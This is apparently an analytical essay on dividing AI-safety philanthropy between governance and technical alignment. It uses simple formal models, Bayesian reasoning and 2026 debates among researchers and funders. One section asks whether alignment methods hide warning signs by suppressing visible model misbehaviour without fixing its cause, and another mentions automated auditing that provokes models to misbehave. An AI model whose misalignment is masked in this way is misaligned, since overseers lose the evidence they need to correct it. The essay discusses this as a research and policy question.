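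Donors who hold shares in AI companies don't always favor technical research, which rarely threatens a company's profits. For example, Tallinn's stated priorities, listed by Manifund, include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could reduce the value of an AI investment. A donor's shares are a reason to examine the donor's arguments more closely, but they don't show which kind of work the donor will fund.

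#### Funders who follow each other

Funders share donors, advice and evaluators, so their agreement on a field is weaker evidence than if they had chosen it independently. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors. Moskovitz's money reaches grantees through Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons. Tallinn made his $10 million for the first Lightcone round conditional on another $10 million from other funders. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, is spending most of its remaining money through the same round.

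Cooperation of this kind can save time and prevent two funders from each waiting for the other to pay, but it makes their agreement less informative. If *n* judgements have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Manifund's table covers 13 funders. If the correlation between their views were 0.5, which is only a guess, their 13 judgements would carry less information than two independent ones.

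## Formal models of how to split the money

Funders who share advisers and donors can't learn much from one another's choices. An alternative is to calculate the split with a formal model, which specifies how spending lowers risk and then finds the best division of a budget. The model can show which beliefs affect the split most, and by how much, but people still have to supply its inputs.

### Logarithmic returns

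The simplest useful model assumes that each doubling of a field's budget adds the same benefit, as the earlier calculations about crowding did. Let *x* be technical spending, *y* governance spending and *B* the total budget. The funder chooses *x* and *y* to maximise

*a* ln *x* + *b* ln *y*, with *x* + *y* = *B*

Here *a* and *b* measure how much good a doubling does in each field. The next dollar does *a*/*x* of good in technical work and *b*/*y* in governance. At the best split these are equal, so

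*x*/*B* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

Someone who thinks doubling technical work does three times as much good as doubling governance work (*a*:*b* = 3:1) would give technical work 75% of the money, while someone who thinks the reverse (1:3) would give it 25%.

Grant records show *x* and *y*, and headcounts show a rough equivalent, but neither shows *a* or *b*. One can use the formula to work backwards from an actual split to the ratio of *a* to *b* that would make it the best one. Governance's share of recorded spending in 2023 was between 11% and 85%, depending on how one classifies the British taskforce, so the implied ratio runs from about 8:1 to 1:6. Even a perfect record would give only the ratio that funders would have to believe in for their split to make sense, and they could be wrong.

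The model can also be used to calculate the loss from misjudging the ratio. Suppose the true ratio is 3:1 and a funder who believes it is 1:3 puts only 25% into technical work. With *a* + *b* scaled to 1, the loss is ½ ln 3, or 0.55, which is equivalent to splitting the money correctly but having only 58% of it (e^−0.55). An even split wastes the equivalent of 12% of the budget, whichever view is right. A funder who gives both views even odds should therefore divide the money evenly, provided the whole budget could do the same amount of good under either view.

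This advice is for someone who controls the whole budget. Suppose other donors have given $60 million to technical work and $40 million to governance, and a new donor has $10 million. A donor who favors technical work 3:1 wants the technical total to reach $82.5 million, so all $10 million should go there. A donor who thinks the fields are equally promising wants $55 million in each, so all $10 million should go to governance.

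The logarithm is itself an assumption. It makes the marginal return fall by half whenever spending doubles. Here is the best technical share under other rates of decline, for someone who thinks a technical dollar does three times as much good as a governance dollar when the two budgets are equal:

| Fall in marginal return when spending doubles | Best technical share |
|---|---|
| 29% | 90% |
| 50% (logarithmic) | 75% |
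| 75% | 63% |

The S-process avoids choosing a formula by having evaluators draw a curve for each applicant, but the curves are still their judgements.

### Substitutes and complements

In the logarithmic model, progress in one field never changes the value of progress in the other. Allan Dafoe has remarked that governance and technical safety are sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements, which means that this is often false. Accounting for these interactions can reverse the ranking of the two fields.

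Let *t* = 0.5 be the chance that technical work succeeds and *g* = 0.2 the chance that governance succeeds. Assume for now that the two are independent.

If success in either field is enough to avoid a catastrophe, the chance of a good outcome is 1 − (1 − *t*)(1 − *g*), or 60%. Raising the odds of technical success then helps only in the 80% of cases where governance would have failed, while raising the odds of governance success helps only in the 50% where technical work would have failed. If a good outcome requires success in both, its chance is *tg*, or 10%, and progress in one field helps only when the other succeeds.

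| | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome | 60% | 10% |
| Value of one more point of *t* | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
| Value of one more point of *g* | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

With the same *t* and *g*, technical work is ahead if either success is enough, and governance is ahead if both are necessary. More generally, an extra percentage point of probability is worth more in the field likelier to succeed when either success is enough, and in the other field when both are necessary. A funder who can't tell which case applies can weight the two columns by the probability of each case. On these numbers, technical work is then ahead only if the chance that both are necessary is below 50%.

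These values are per point of probability, not per dollar. If either success is enough, governance funding has to add 1.6 times as many points per dollar as technical funding to be equally valuable. If both are necessary, technical funding has to add 2.5 times as many points per dollar as governance funding.

Governance and technical work may not succeed independently of each other either. If both tend to succeed in the same circumstances, such as when the leading developers are cautious, governance will seldom succeed when technical work fails, so it is worth less as a backup.

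Most real plans mix the two cases. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes two. Plan A is a global pause on AI development, hopefully lasting decades, during which people either solve alignment or make the pause permanent. In Plan C, which is for a world where the race continues, the companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their lead over the others lasts, and spend that time on alignment research with the help of very advanced AI.

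Let *g* now be the chance of a pause, *p* the chance that things go well with one, and *r* the chance that they go well if the race continues. The overall chance of a good outcome is

*gp* + (1 − *g*)*r*

With invented values of *g* = 0.2, *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.3, this is 40%. Raising *g* by one percentage point adds *p* − *r*, or 0.5 points, because a pause helps only as far as it improves on the race. Raising *r* by one point adds 1 − *g*, or 0.8 points.

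Alexander argues against the view that AI companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. He objects that this sacrifices Plan C for a tiny increase in the chance of Plan A, or for none. On the numbers above, a unilateral stop that raises *g* by one point is worthwhile only if it lowers *r* by less than about 0.6 points. Someone who thinks that nobody can align superintelligence during a race puts *r* near zero, and so loses almost nothing by giving up Plan C. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the value of *r*, which is mostly a technical question.

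### The price of a month

Slowing AI down also gives technical researchers more time. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, a 2024 forum post, compares the value of that time with the value of hiring more researchers. Its numbers imply that alignment progress is proportional to *T*√*N*, where *T* is the time available and *N* is the number of trained researchers. If regulation doubled the time, and twice as many researchers could be trained as a result, there would be 2.8 times as much progress. Hiring alone would require eight times as many researchers to achieve the same progress.

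The post put safety spending at up to $200 million a year, so an eightfold increase meant $1.6 billion. Its guess was that doubling the time would take a ten-year delay and cost AI companies about $5 trillion, which they would fight hard to avoid. Donors would pay only for a campaign for the delay, so they need to know the campaign's cost and its chance of success.

The assumption that eight times the money buys eight times the researchers also looks doubtful. In 2026, philanthropists expected to give $1.85 billion to AI safety, including governance, which is already more than the post's target. But McAleese's count of technical staff only doubled between 2022 and 2025.

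The same formula gives a rough estimate of what a month of delay is worth. If 600 technical researchers each cost $400,000 a year, including computing, the total is $20 million a month. If they have five years, one extra month raises progress by 1.7%. Achieving the same gain by hiring would take 3.4% more researchers, or about 20 people, who would cost $40 million over the five years. A campaign expected to produce a month of delay for less than $40 million is therefore a better use of money than hiring.

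The five years cancel out of this calculation, so the break-even price is always two months of the field's costs. That price rises as the field grows, because more researchers can use the extra month. It also depends on how well researchers can work in parallel, since extra people help less when many steps have to happen in sequence. Replacing the square root with a fourth root doubles the break-even price to $80 million, and matching a doubling of both time and staff through hiring alone would then take 32 times as many researchers.

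All this treats every month as equally productive, but a month of delay today could be worth much less than one just before superintelligence. The 2024 post points out that regulation may slow AI more at the beginning than near the end, when alignment research may achieve more per month. Plan C is based on the same idea, since companies would save their lead until they had very advanced AI to do research with.

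### Herd and cousin_it on aligning AI or slowing it down

In November 2026, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it debated this choice directly in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*. They exchanged statements in private and revised them in response to each other until both were ready to publish. They report that they convinced each other on many points and that their positions "converged a lot", unlike in their previous debate.

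Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), an AI-written satirical summary, gives the main arguments. cousin_it thinks activism to slow AI down is undervalued and some money should move towards it, because AI companies move faster than society and technical work isn't the only way to make a technology safer. For example, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader never worked on car technology, and cars still became safer.

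Herd argues that the answer depends on the project, and that broad arguments can't settle which projects are best. The post includes simple mathematical models and a linked spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates. Two people who disagree can compare entries to find the source of their disagreement, but the spreadsheet can't show whose estimate is right. In the formulas above, the most likely sources of disagreement are the chance of success if the race continues, how much is lost by a month's delay, and how much an extra researcher adds.

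According to Barlark, Herd's top priority is to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. Herd thinks people are largely guessing at present. A better answer would help with the first of those entries, and even a donor who ends up funding a slowdown would need technical research to get one.

#### Does alignment work hide warning signs?

One argument in the exchange is that some alignment work does net harm because it hides evidence of misalignment. Like the earlier equilibrium argument, it assumes that rarer failures lead to less effort on safety. Such work may also stop visible misbehaviour without fixing its cause.

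Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, describes the wider dispute over "prosaic" alignment, which means making current kinds of models behave with current kinds of methods. Critics add that this work speeds companies up, because they can't release a model until it behaves acceptably, and that the methods probably won't work on superintelligence. Defenders think researchers are learning things that might carry over to superintelligence. They say the methods could at least make it safe to use AI a generation or two more advanced than would otherwise be possible, which could then speed up alignment research.

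In the substitutes and complements example, suppose a technical project raises *t* by one point but lowers *g* by *h* points, because it makes alarming failures rarer. If either success is enough, the project does net harm only when *h* is above 1.6. If both are necessary, it does net harm when *h* is above 0.4. People who think the world needs both good methods and strong rules therefore have more reason to worry about lost warnings, since a harm a quarter as large would cancel the project's benefit.

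The reply in the exchange is that leaving alignment work until the last minute, after warnings have come, would be reckless, because nobody can be sure that a warning will arrive in time, that it will be small enough to survive, or that governments will respond to it sensibly. Researchers would also have less experience to draw on when they started.

According to the same exchange, ideally fewer than 5% of alignment staff at AI companies would quit in public protest, and more people would do so from capabilities work. Herd worries that if everyone who is concerned leaves, only the optimists will remain. Halberstadt similarly argues that an equally talented engineer who cares less about catastrophic risk would fill the vacancy. A commenter objected that if the replacement were as good, the person who left could do more good elsewhere, for example at METR, and that companies sometimes fail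 to find strong candidates for such posts.

#### Where they converged

Herd and cousin_it recommended urgent work on alignment, on slowing down, and on better models for choosing between the two. That is reasonable advice for a whole community, but it doesn't specify what percentage a funder should give to each. In the logarithmic model, people who believe the ratio is 3:1 and people who believe it is 1:3 would also agree to fund both.

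Their agreement also covers only slowing AI down, which is one part of governance. It doesn't cover incident reporting, whistleblower protection, most of SB 53, or policies on who controls advanced AI. Someone could reasonably think a campaign for a pause is hopeless and ordinary regulation is the best use of the next dollar, or the reverse.

### How much to spend in total

Economists have mostly modelled how large the whole budget should be. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones argues that similar spending could be worthwhile if AI poses at least as large a risk.

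In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk. At the best split,

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income people spend on reducing the risk, and *δ* is the size of the risk. *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. US agencies commonly value a life at $10 million, which makes *V* about 180. With *η* at 0.01 and *δ* at 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of their income on reducing the risk.

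The full calculation gives 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It assumes a 1% risk, half of which no amount of money can remove, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with a range of values for these inputs. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations.

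Using Jones's figure of $85,000 for US GDP per person, 1% of US GDP is about $290 billion, more than 150 times what AI safety philanthropists expected to give in 2026. If he is even roughly right, both AI governance and technical safety get far too little funding. But his model doesn't help a funder choose between them, because it uses a single curve for all kinds of risk reduction.

The curve is also an assumption, and it differs greatly from what some donors use. At Jones's baseline values, even the first dollars reduce the risk by only one percentage point per $84 trillion. Zach Stein-Perlman's threshold for charities was $3 billion per "1% future-improvement". If that is roughly a one-point cut in risk, the two figures differ by a factor of about 28,000. Starting from a 50% risk instead of 1% would reduce the factor to about 560. Part of the remaining gap is probably due to Jones designing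 his curve for spending on a national scale. The curve is almost straight at the scale of philanthropy, so it leaves out the possibility that the first billion dollars does far more good than the hundredth billion.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion about the total. They find that even at a very low estimate of the risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. But they compare a risky future with one in which the payment guarantees a good outcome, so their result is the most that safety would be worth. They don't estimate what actual spending would achieve.

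### Computing power for safety research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how one AI company divides its computing power. At the start, 50% goes to capability research, 45% to serving customers and 5% to safety research. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts. A regulator can move computing power into safety research, but only if this reduces service to customers by no more than a set amount.

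The chance of catastrophe in a given month is

[*h* + *k* × speed of progress] × e^−*S*

Here *h* is the danger of having AI at its current level for a month, *k* is the danger of each further step in capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves all later danger, so early research is more valuable than late research.

If the regulator takes the extra computing power from customers and uses more of it early, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. Under the same limit, slowing capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point.

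Both reductions depend on a learning rate that nobody has measured. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the learning rate so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the 75% to 40%, a figure that is also the group's judgement. At that rate, a year of safety research at the 5% share would remove about 64% of all later danger. For the 25% case, Gan assumed that a pause would cut the danger in the same proportion, which is why the extra research removes about half of the cumulative danger in both cases.

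A further assumption is that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of computing power. Tripling safety's share would then speed up learning by only 37%. Data exist for some inputs. In one week of 2026, for example, safety used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power. But such figures don't measure how much danger the research removes.

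Gan mainly asks whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power. Taking it from customers loses less value if they would receive more than 63.5% of it once the period ends, because slowing capability research would then delay a large improvement in their service. This comparison does not address the choice between technical and governance grants.

The model does include both governance and technical safety work, though, because safety research gets the extra computing power only if a regulator can require it. On Gan's numbers, a campaign that raised the chance of such a rule by one percentage point would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.24 percentage points if the starting risk is 75%, and by 0.11 points if it is 25%. The benefit would be smaller if safety teams learned less from the extra computing power than Gan assumes, or if companies could pass off capability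 research as safety research, which regulators would find hard to detect.

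## Why prior beliefs still decide the comparison

Every model of how to split the money needs inputs that nobody has measured, such as the chance that alignment research will succeed. Funders fill those gaps with a *prior*, their belief before seeing a given piece of evidence. Two funders with different priors should come closer to agreement as they read the same evidence, but the evidence on AI governance and technical safety is so imprecise that their views would hardly change.

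### Two funders read the same evidence

We can compare the two using the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the marginal return on governance to the marginal return on technical work. A value of +1 means the next governance dollar does ten times as much good as the next technical dollar, 0 means they do equal good, and −1 means the technical dollar does ten times as much.

Suppose one funder's prior is a bell curve centred on +1 and another's is centred on −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first funder still thinks there is a 16% chance that technical work is the better buy. Both then read the whole public record. Taken alone, it suggests that the fields are equal (a centre of 0), with a standard error of *e*. Bayes' rule weights the prior and the evidence by their precision, which is one over the squared error, so

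new centre = old centre × *e*² / (*e*² + 1)

| Error of the evidence | New centres | Advantage each funder sees | Governance's share of each budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | +1 and −1 | 10 times | 91% and 9% |
| 3 | +0.9 and −0.9 | 7.9 times | 89% and 11% |
| 1 | +0.5 and −0.5 | 3.2 times | 76% and 24% |
| 0.5 | +0.2 and −0.2 | 1.6 times | 61% and 39% |

The last column applies the logarithmic model, treating the ratio as the one that would hold if both fields had equal budgets.

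An error of 3 on the log scale means that the evidence could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. Errors this large come from multiplying several uncertain numbers together. In 2023 the crowding calculation favoured governance by eight to one or technical work by nearly six to one, depending on how one classified a single British programme, which is an error of roughly 0.8. AI Safety Camp's cost per new researcher ran from $2,900 to $187,000, depending on the budget and the definition of success, which is an error of about 0.9 either side of the middle.

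The largest error comes from converting researchers or laws into a lower chance of catastrophe. Jones's curve and Stein-Perlman's threshold differed by a factor of 28,000, or 4.4 on this scale, partly because Jones designed his curve for national budgets. If the conversion has an error of 1.9 in each field, it contributes about 2.7 to the error in the ratio. If the three sources of error are independent, the total error is √(0.8² + 0.9² + 2.7²), or about 3.

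These sizes are rough guesses, but they give some idea of where better data would help. Perfect grant records and a perfect comparison group would remove the first two errors and leave an error of 2.7, and the funders would still end up at +0.88 and −0.88.

The example is also optimistic because the two funders agree on what the evidence means. Real funders often disagree, because their beliefs about AI and politics affect how they interpret it.

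### The beliefs that set the split

Sometimes a portfolio follows directly from the funder's prior beliefs. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* takes the view that an unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe, and that current trends lead to one by default. The strategy is therefore to look only for projects that might delay or avert it, including technical work ambitious enough to apply to strongly superintelligent systems.

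The earlier formula for the chance of a good outcome, *gp* + (1 − *g*)*r*, can show how much each belief matters. In it, *g* is the chance of a slowdown, *p* is the chance of a good outcome with a slowdown, and *r* is the chance of a good outcome if the race continues. We can set *r* = *tc*, where *t* is the chance that researchers find working methods in time and *c* is the chance that companies adopt them unprompted.

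This comparison assumes that doubling either field's budget multiplies its odds of success by the same factor. Apart from a shared constant, a doubling is then worth *ct*(1 − *t*) in technical work and *g*(*p* − *tc*) in governance. Governance's share of the budget is its value divided by the sum of the two values. The starting values are invented, and each row changes only the values listed in it.

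| Belief | Governance's share |
|---|---|
| Starting point: *t* = 50%, *c* = 60%, *g* = 20%, *p* = 80% | 40% |
| Alignment is very hard: *t* = 5% | 84% |
| Alignment is nearly solved: *t* = 95% | 62% |
| AI arrives sooner, which halves *t* | 54% |
| AI arrives sooner, which halves *g* | 25% |
| AI arrives sooner, which halves both | 37% |
| Companies usually adopt safety methods: *c* = 90% | 24% |
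| Companies rarely do: *c* = 20% | 74% |
| Governments would manage a slowdown badly: *p* = 50% | 21% |
| A slowdown is almost unachievable: *g* = 2% | 6% |
| A slowdown is fairly likely: *g* = 40% | 57% |

#### How hard alignment is, and how soon AI arrives

Jan Leike, who has led an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved*, from early 2026, that the problem increasingly looks solvable. His main evidence was automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to get a model to misbehave and another judges the result. By that measure, Anthropic's models became a lot more aligned over six months of 2025, and simple interventions were very effective. Leike thinks people won't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it.

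In September 2026 Hubinger said that Anthropic has no plan for solving the alignment problem and isn't on course to find one, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger and Leike may disagree less than this suggests, since Leike also calls the alignment of superintelligence unsolved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position between theirs, arguing that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough for the higher stakes.

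In the table, technical work gets less money at both extremes of *t*, because more research seldom succeeds at 5% and is seldom needed at 95%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso took the second view and quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Leike is also optimistic but concluded that researchers have to keep working.

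Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive vary widely, even within one organisation. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away, but one researcher said 52 (MIRI, 2024). Sempere's 2022 estimate for GovAI assumed only a 12% chance that powerful AI would arrive before 2030. By contrast, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI systems will "soon be superhuman" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

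A shorter deadline hurts the slower field more, so it can shift the funding split toward either governance or technical safety. If it halves both fields' chances of success, the split hardly changes. This may be part of why Dickens and Resolution disagree.

#### Whether companies and governments will act

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies can push each other to adopt safety practices through a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy published safety methods and responsible companies attract the best staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He is describing his own company's strategy, and the essay's evidence for this is his experience of hiring.

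Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes the opposite view, calling a race between unregulated companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Transformer reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell said safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer and won't do so without regulation. Amodei partly agrees, since he also wants binding laws. Changing *c* from 90% to 20% moves governance's share by 50 points. The real effect may be larger, because the formula counts only slowdowns, and a law could also require companies to use a known method without slowing them down.

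*Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports two views on whether governments can act in time. The journalist Casey Newton doubts it, because Congress never passed meaningful regulation of social media and AI is developing much faster. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, predicts that a bill regulating the most advanced models will pass in the first months of 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree. Governments would also have to act well. If a badly run slowdown left the chance of a good outcome at 30%, the same as in a race, the formula would give governance a value of zero.

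MIRI wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and called this the most viable path in its communications strategy (MIRI, 2024). *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that the campaign to slow AI through regulation "cannot possibly work". Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he thinks a slowdown is necessary.

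AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* criticizes people in AI safety for meeting enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm but treating political ones as reasons to give up. If that is right, some funders may have set *g* near 2% out of habit, and that value alone is enough to cut governance's share to 6%.

### What has changed people's minds

MIRI has changed its mind more than once. Its founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, but decided a few years later that such AI would be dangerous. For most of the next two decades it worked mainly on alignment research and building a community around that research. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, a change it announced in its 2024 strategy update. By the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) described itself as having a communications team and a governance team.

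According to the update, MIRI made the change because its own research programme from 2017 had "largely failed", in the words of its then leader Nate Soares, and the rest of the field seemed too slow. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also more impressive than some staff had expected, and politicians and the public took the risk more seriously than MIRI had predicted. An article by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking attendees for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

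The research failures and the new models lowered MIRI's estimate of *t*, and the political reception raised its estimate of *g*. None of this was evidence about costs or past grants. MIRI still considered its policy work "very unlikely to save us", though more likely to than any other plan it knew of. *Seth Herd's Shortform* likewise explains the strategy as the least hopeless option for people who think doom is about 99% likely.

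The formula gives the same result. When *g* is only 2%, governance gets 73% of the money if *t* is 1%, but 6% if *t* is 50%. So MIRI's pessimism about alignment probably mattered more than its new hopes for politics. Someone who answered critics on MIRI's behalf said that without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

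The evidence for that premise is weaker than it looks. A commenter on the update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the core problem, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure doesn't show that the problem is hopeless. MIRI's research manager, Lisa Thiergart, also dissented, expecting more impact in the next one to three years from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation.

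Some donors supported MIRI after it changed direction. It raised $3.4 million of a $6 million target in its 2025 fundraiser, then received $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Because these gifts followed the change, they can't have prompted it.

Other people have changed their views in different directions. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He found current models more aligned than he had expected. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that companies must slow down, partly because AI had advanced so quickly since the summer. MIRI, Dalrymple and Amodei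 all cite how AI models or politicians behaved, and none of them cites a programme evaluation.

### Cheaper research and a new Congress

AI systems now do much of the work in alignment research. Leike reported that at Anthropic, Claude was already writing almost all research code and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers there said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This implies they thought the tools made each remaining person at least 11–33% more productive, and the models have improved a great deal since.

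Whether cheaper research justifies giving technical work more money depends on how quickly its marginal returns fall. Suppose research becomes ten times cheaper for everyone. A dollar then buys ten times as much, but the field also already has ten times as much research. If returns are logarithmic, each extra unit is worth a tenth as much as before, so the best split between governance and technical work doesn't change. If marginal returns fall by only 29% with each doubling of research, a dollar of technical funding becomes 3.2 times as valuable, a shift of 0.5 on the two funders' scale. If they fall by 75%, that dollar loses nine tenths of its value.

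Reliable knowledge may also grow more slowly than the volume of research. A commenter on Leike's post argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model tend to make the same ones. By the formula for correlated funders, a thousand AI reviewers whose judgements have an average correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent reviewers. A funder who takes this seriously might pay for human replication or checks by unrelated models before more automated output.

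The 2026 midterms made federal AI legislation more likely, but Democrats probably won't have enough seats to override a veto on their own. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought they might win 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if everyone votes. President Trump can still veto bills, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, so a bill needs either his signature or many Republican votes. Hashim thinks Trump might sign one.

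It is also unclear what voters wanted. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more people named other issues. Voters also passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres, but companies can build them elsewhere. Amodei's proposals for binding safety rules met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

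If the midterms doubled *g* from 20% to 40%, governance's share in the table would rise from 40% to 57%. That assumes the next dollar still affects whether a law passes. If Congress is going to pass a law anyway, the money may do more good by improving its text. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues, for instance, that laws requiring only transparency are no longer sufficient.

### Do priors need an apology?

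A funder could reply that deciding by priors is reasonable. Someone who has spent ten years drafting bills knows things about Congress that no dataset contains, and an experienced researcher can often tell a promising method from a hopeless one. In the example, each funder's prior has an error of 1 and the public record has an error of 3, so each funder should give the prior nine times as much weight as the record.

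This is correct, but both funders can say it. If each thinks the other is equally well informed and that their knowledge is independent, each should treat the other's estimate as evidence with an error of 1, and both would end up at 0. They would learn far more from each other than from everything published on the subject. Herd and cousin_it did something like this when they exchanged arguments and converged. A funder who stays at +0.9 after hearing the other's estimate is in effect claiming to know more than the other.

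Confidence in that claim is weak evidence that it is true. *What just happened?* argues that incentives, especially inside AI companies, produced "extremely motivated reasoning" about what would have happened without alignment work. Campaigners also have incentives to believe that campaigns work.

Forecasts are a better test, because real knowledge of science or politics should help people predict events that others can check. Suppose the governance funder gives a 70% chance that a federal law on frontier AI will pass by the end of June 2027, and the technical funder gives 20%. If it passes, an observer who trusted them equally should now consider the governance funder 3.5 times as likely as the technical funder to understand politics better. If it doesn't, the observer should consider the technical funder about 2.7 times as likely to understand it better. Thiergart's doubts about regulation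 were close to such a forecast, and her three years end in early 2027. Asking all of Hazell's 30 to 60 grantmakers for written forecasts would take little effort.

Scoring old beliefs is less reliable when nobody wrote them down precisely. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues that confidence in the early pessimists' theory should fall because they expected AI to behave like a ruthless optimiser, and today's models look much more human. A pessimist could answer that the prediction was about superintelligence.

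Even a forecaster who predicts every vote in Congress correctly may be wrong about whether the resulting laws lower risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers routinely debate 10% and 20% odds of catastrophe. Nobody can score those odds either.

### Funding both

A funder who doesn't want to wait for the scores could fund both fields. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* calls this the "boring answer", and it is often a good one for a funder large enough to change a field's total budget. In the logarithmic model, an even split wasted far less than a lopsided split that favored the wrong field. Funding both matters even more if avoiding a catastrophe requires success in both.

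Uncertainty alone is no reason to diversify. Suppose a small donor thinks $1 million for technical work would certainly do 1 unit of good, while $1 million for governance has a 40% chance of doing 3 units and a 60% chance of doing half a unit. Giving the full $1 million to governance has an expected value of 1.5 units, compared with 1.25 for an even split. An investor might accept the lower expected value for a safer result, because losing a fortune hurts more than doubling it helps. If the units measure reductions in the probability of catastrophe, the donor has no such reason, because each unit is worth the same.

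*Our grantmaking process*, from a fund that supports work on AI risk, compares the fund's approach to venture capital, in which a few successes pay for many failures. That is a good argument for making many risky grants, but those grants could all be in governance or all in technical safety.

An even split also depends on how the funder draws the categories. Governance gets half if the categories are technical and governance, but two thirds if they are technical research, policy research and advocacy.

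Some grants also work against each other. A funder might suspect that practical alignment work mainly helps companies release models sooner. If that is right, and the funder splits the budget evenly between that work and a campaign for a slowdown, the two grants may offset each other.
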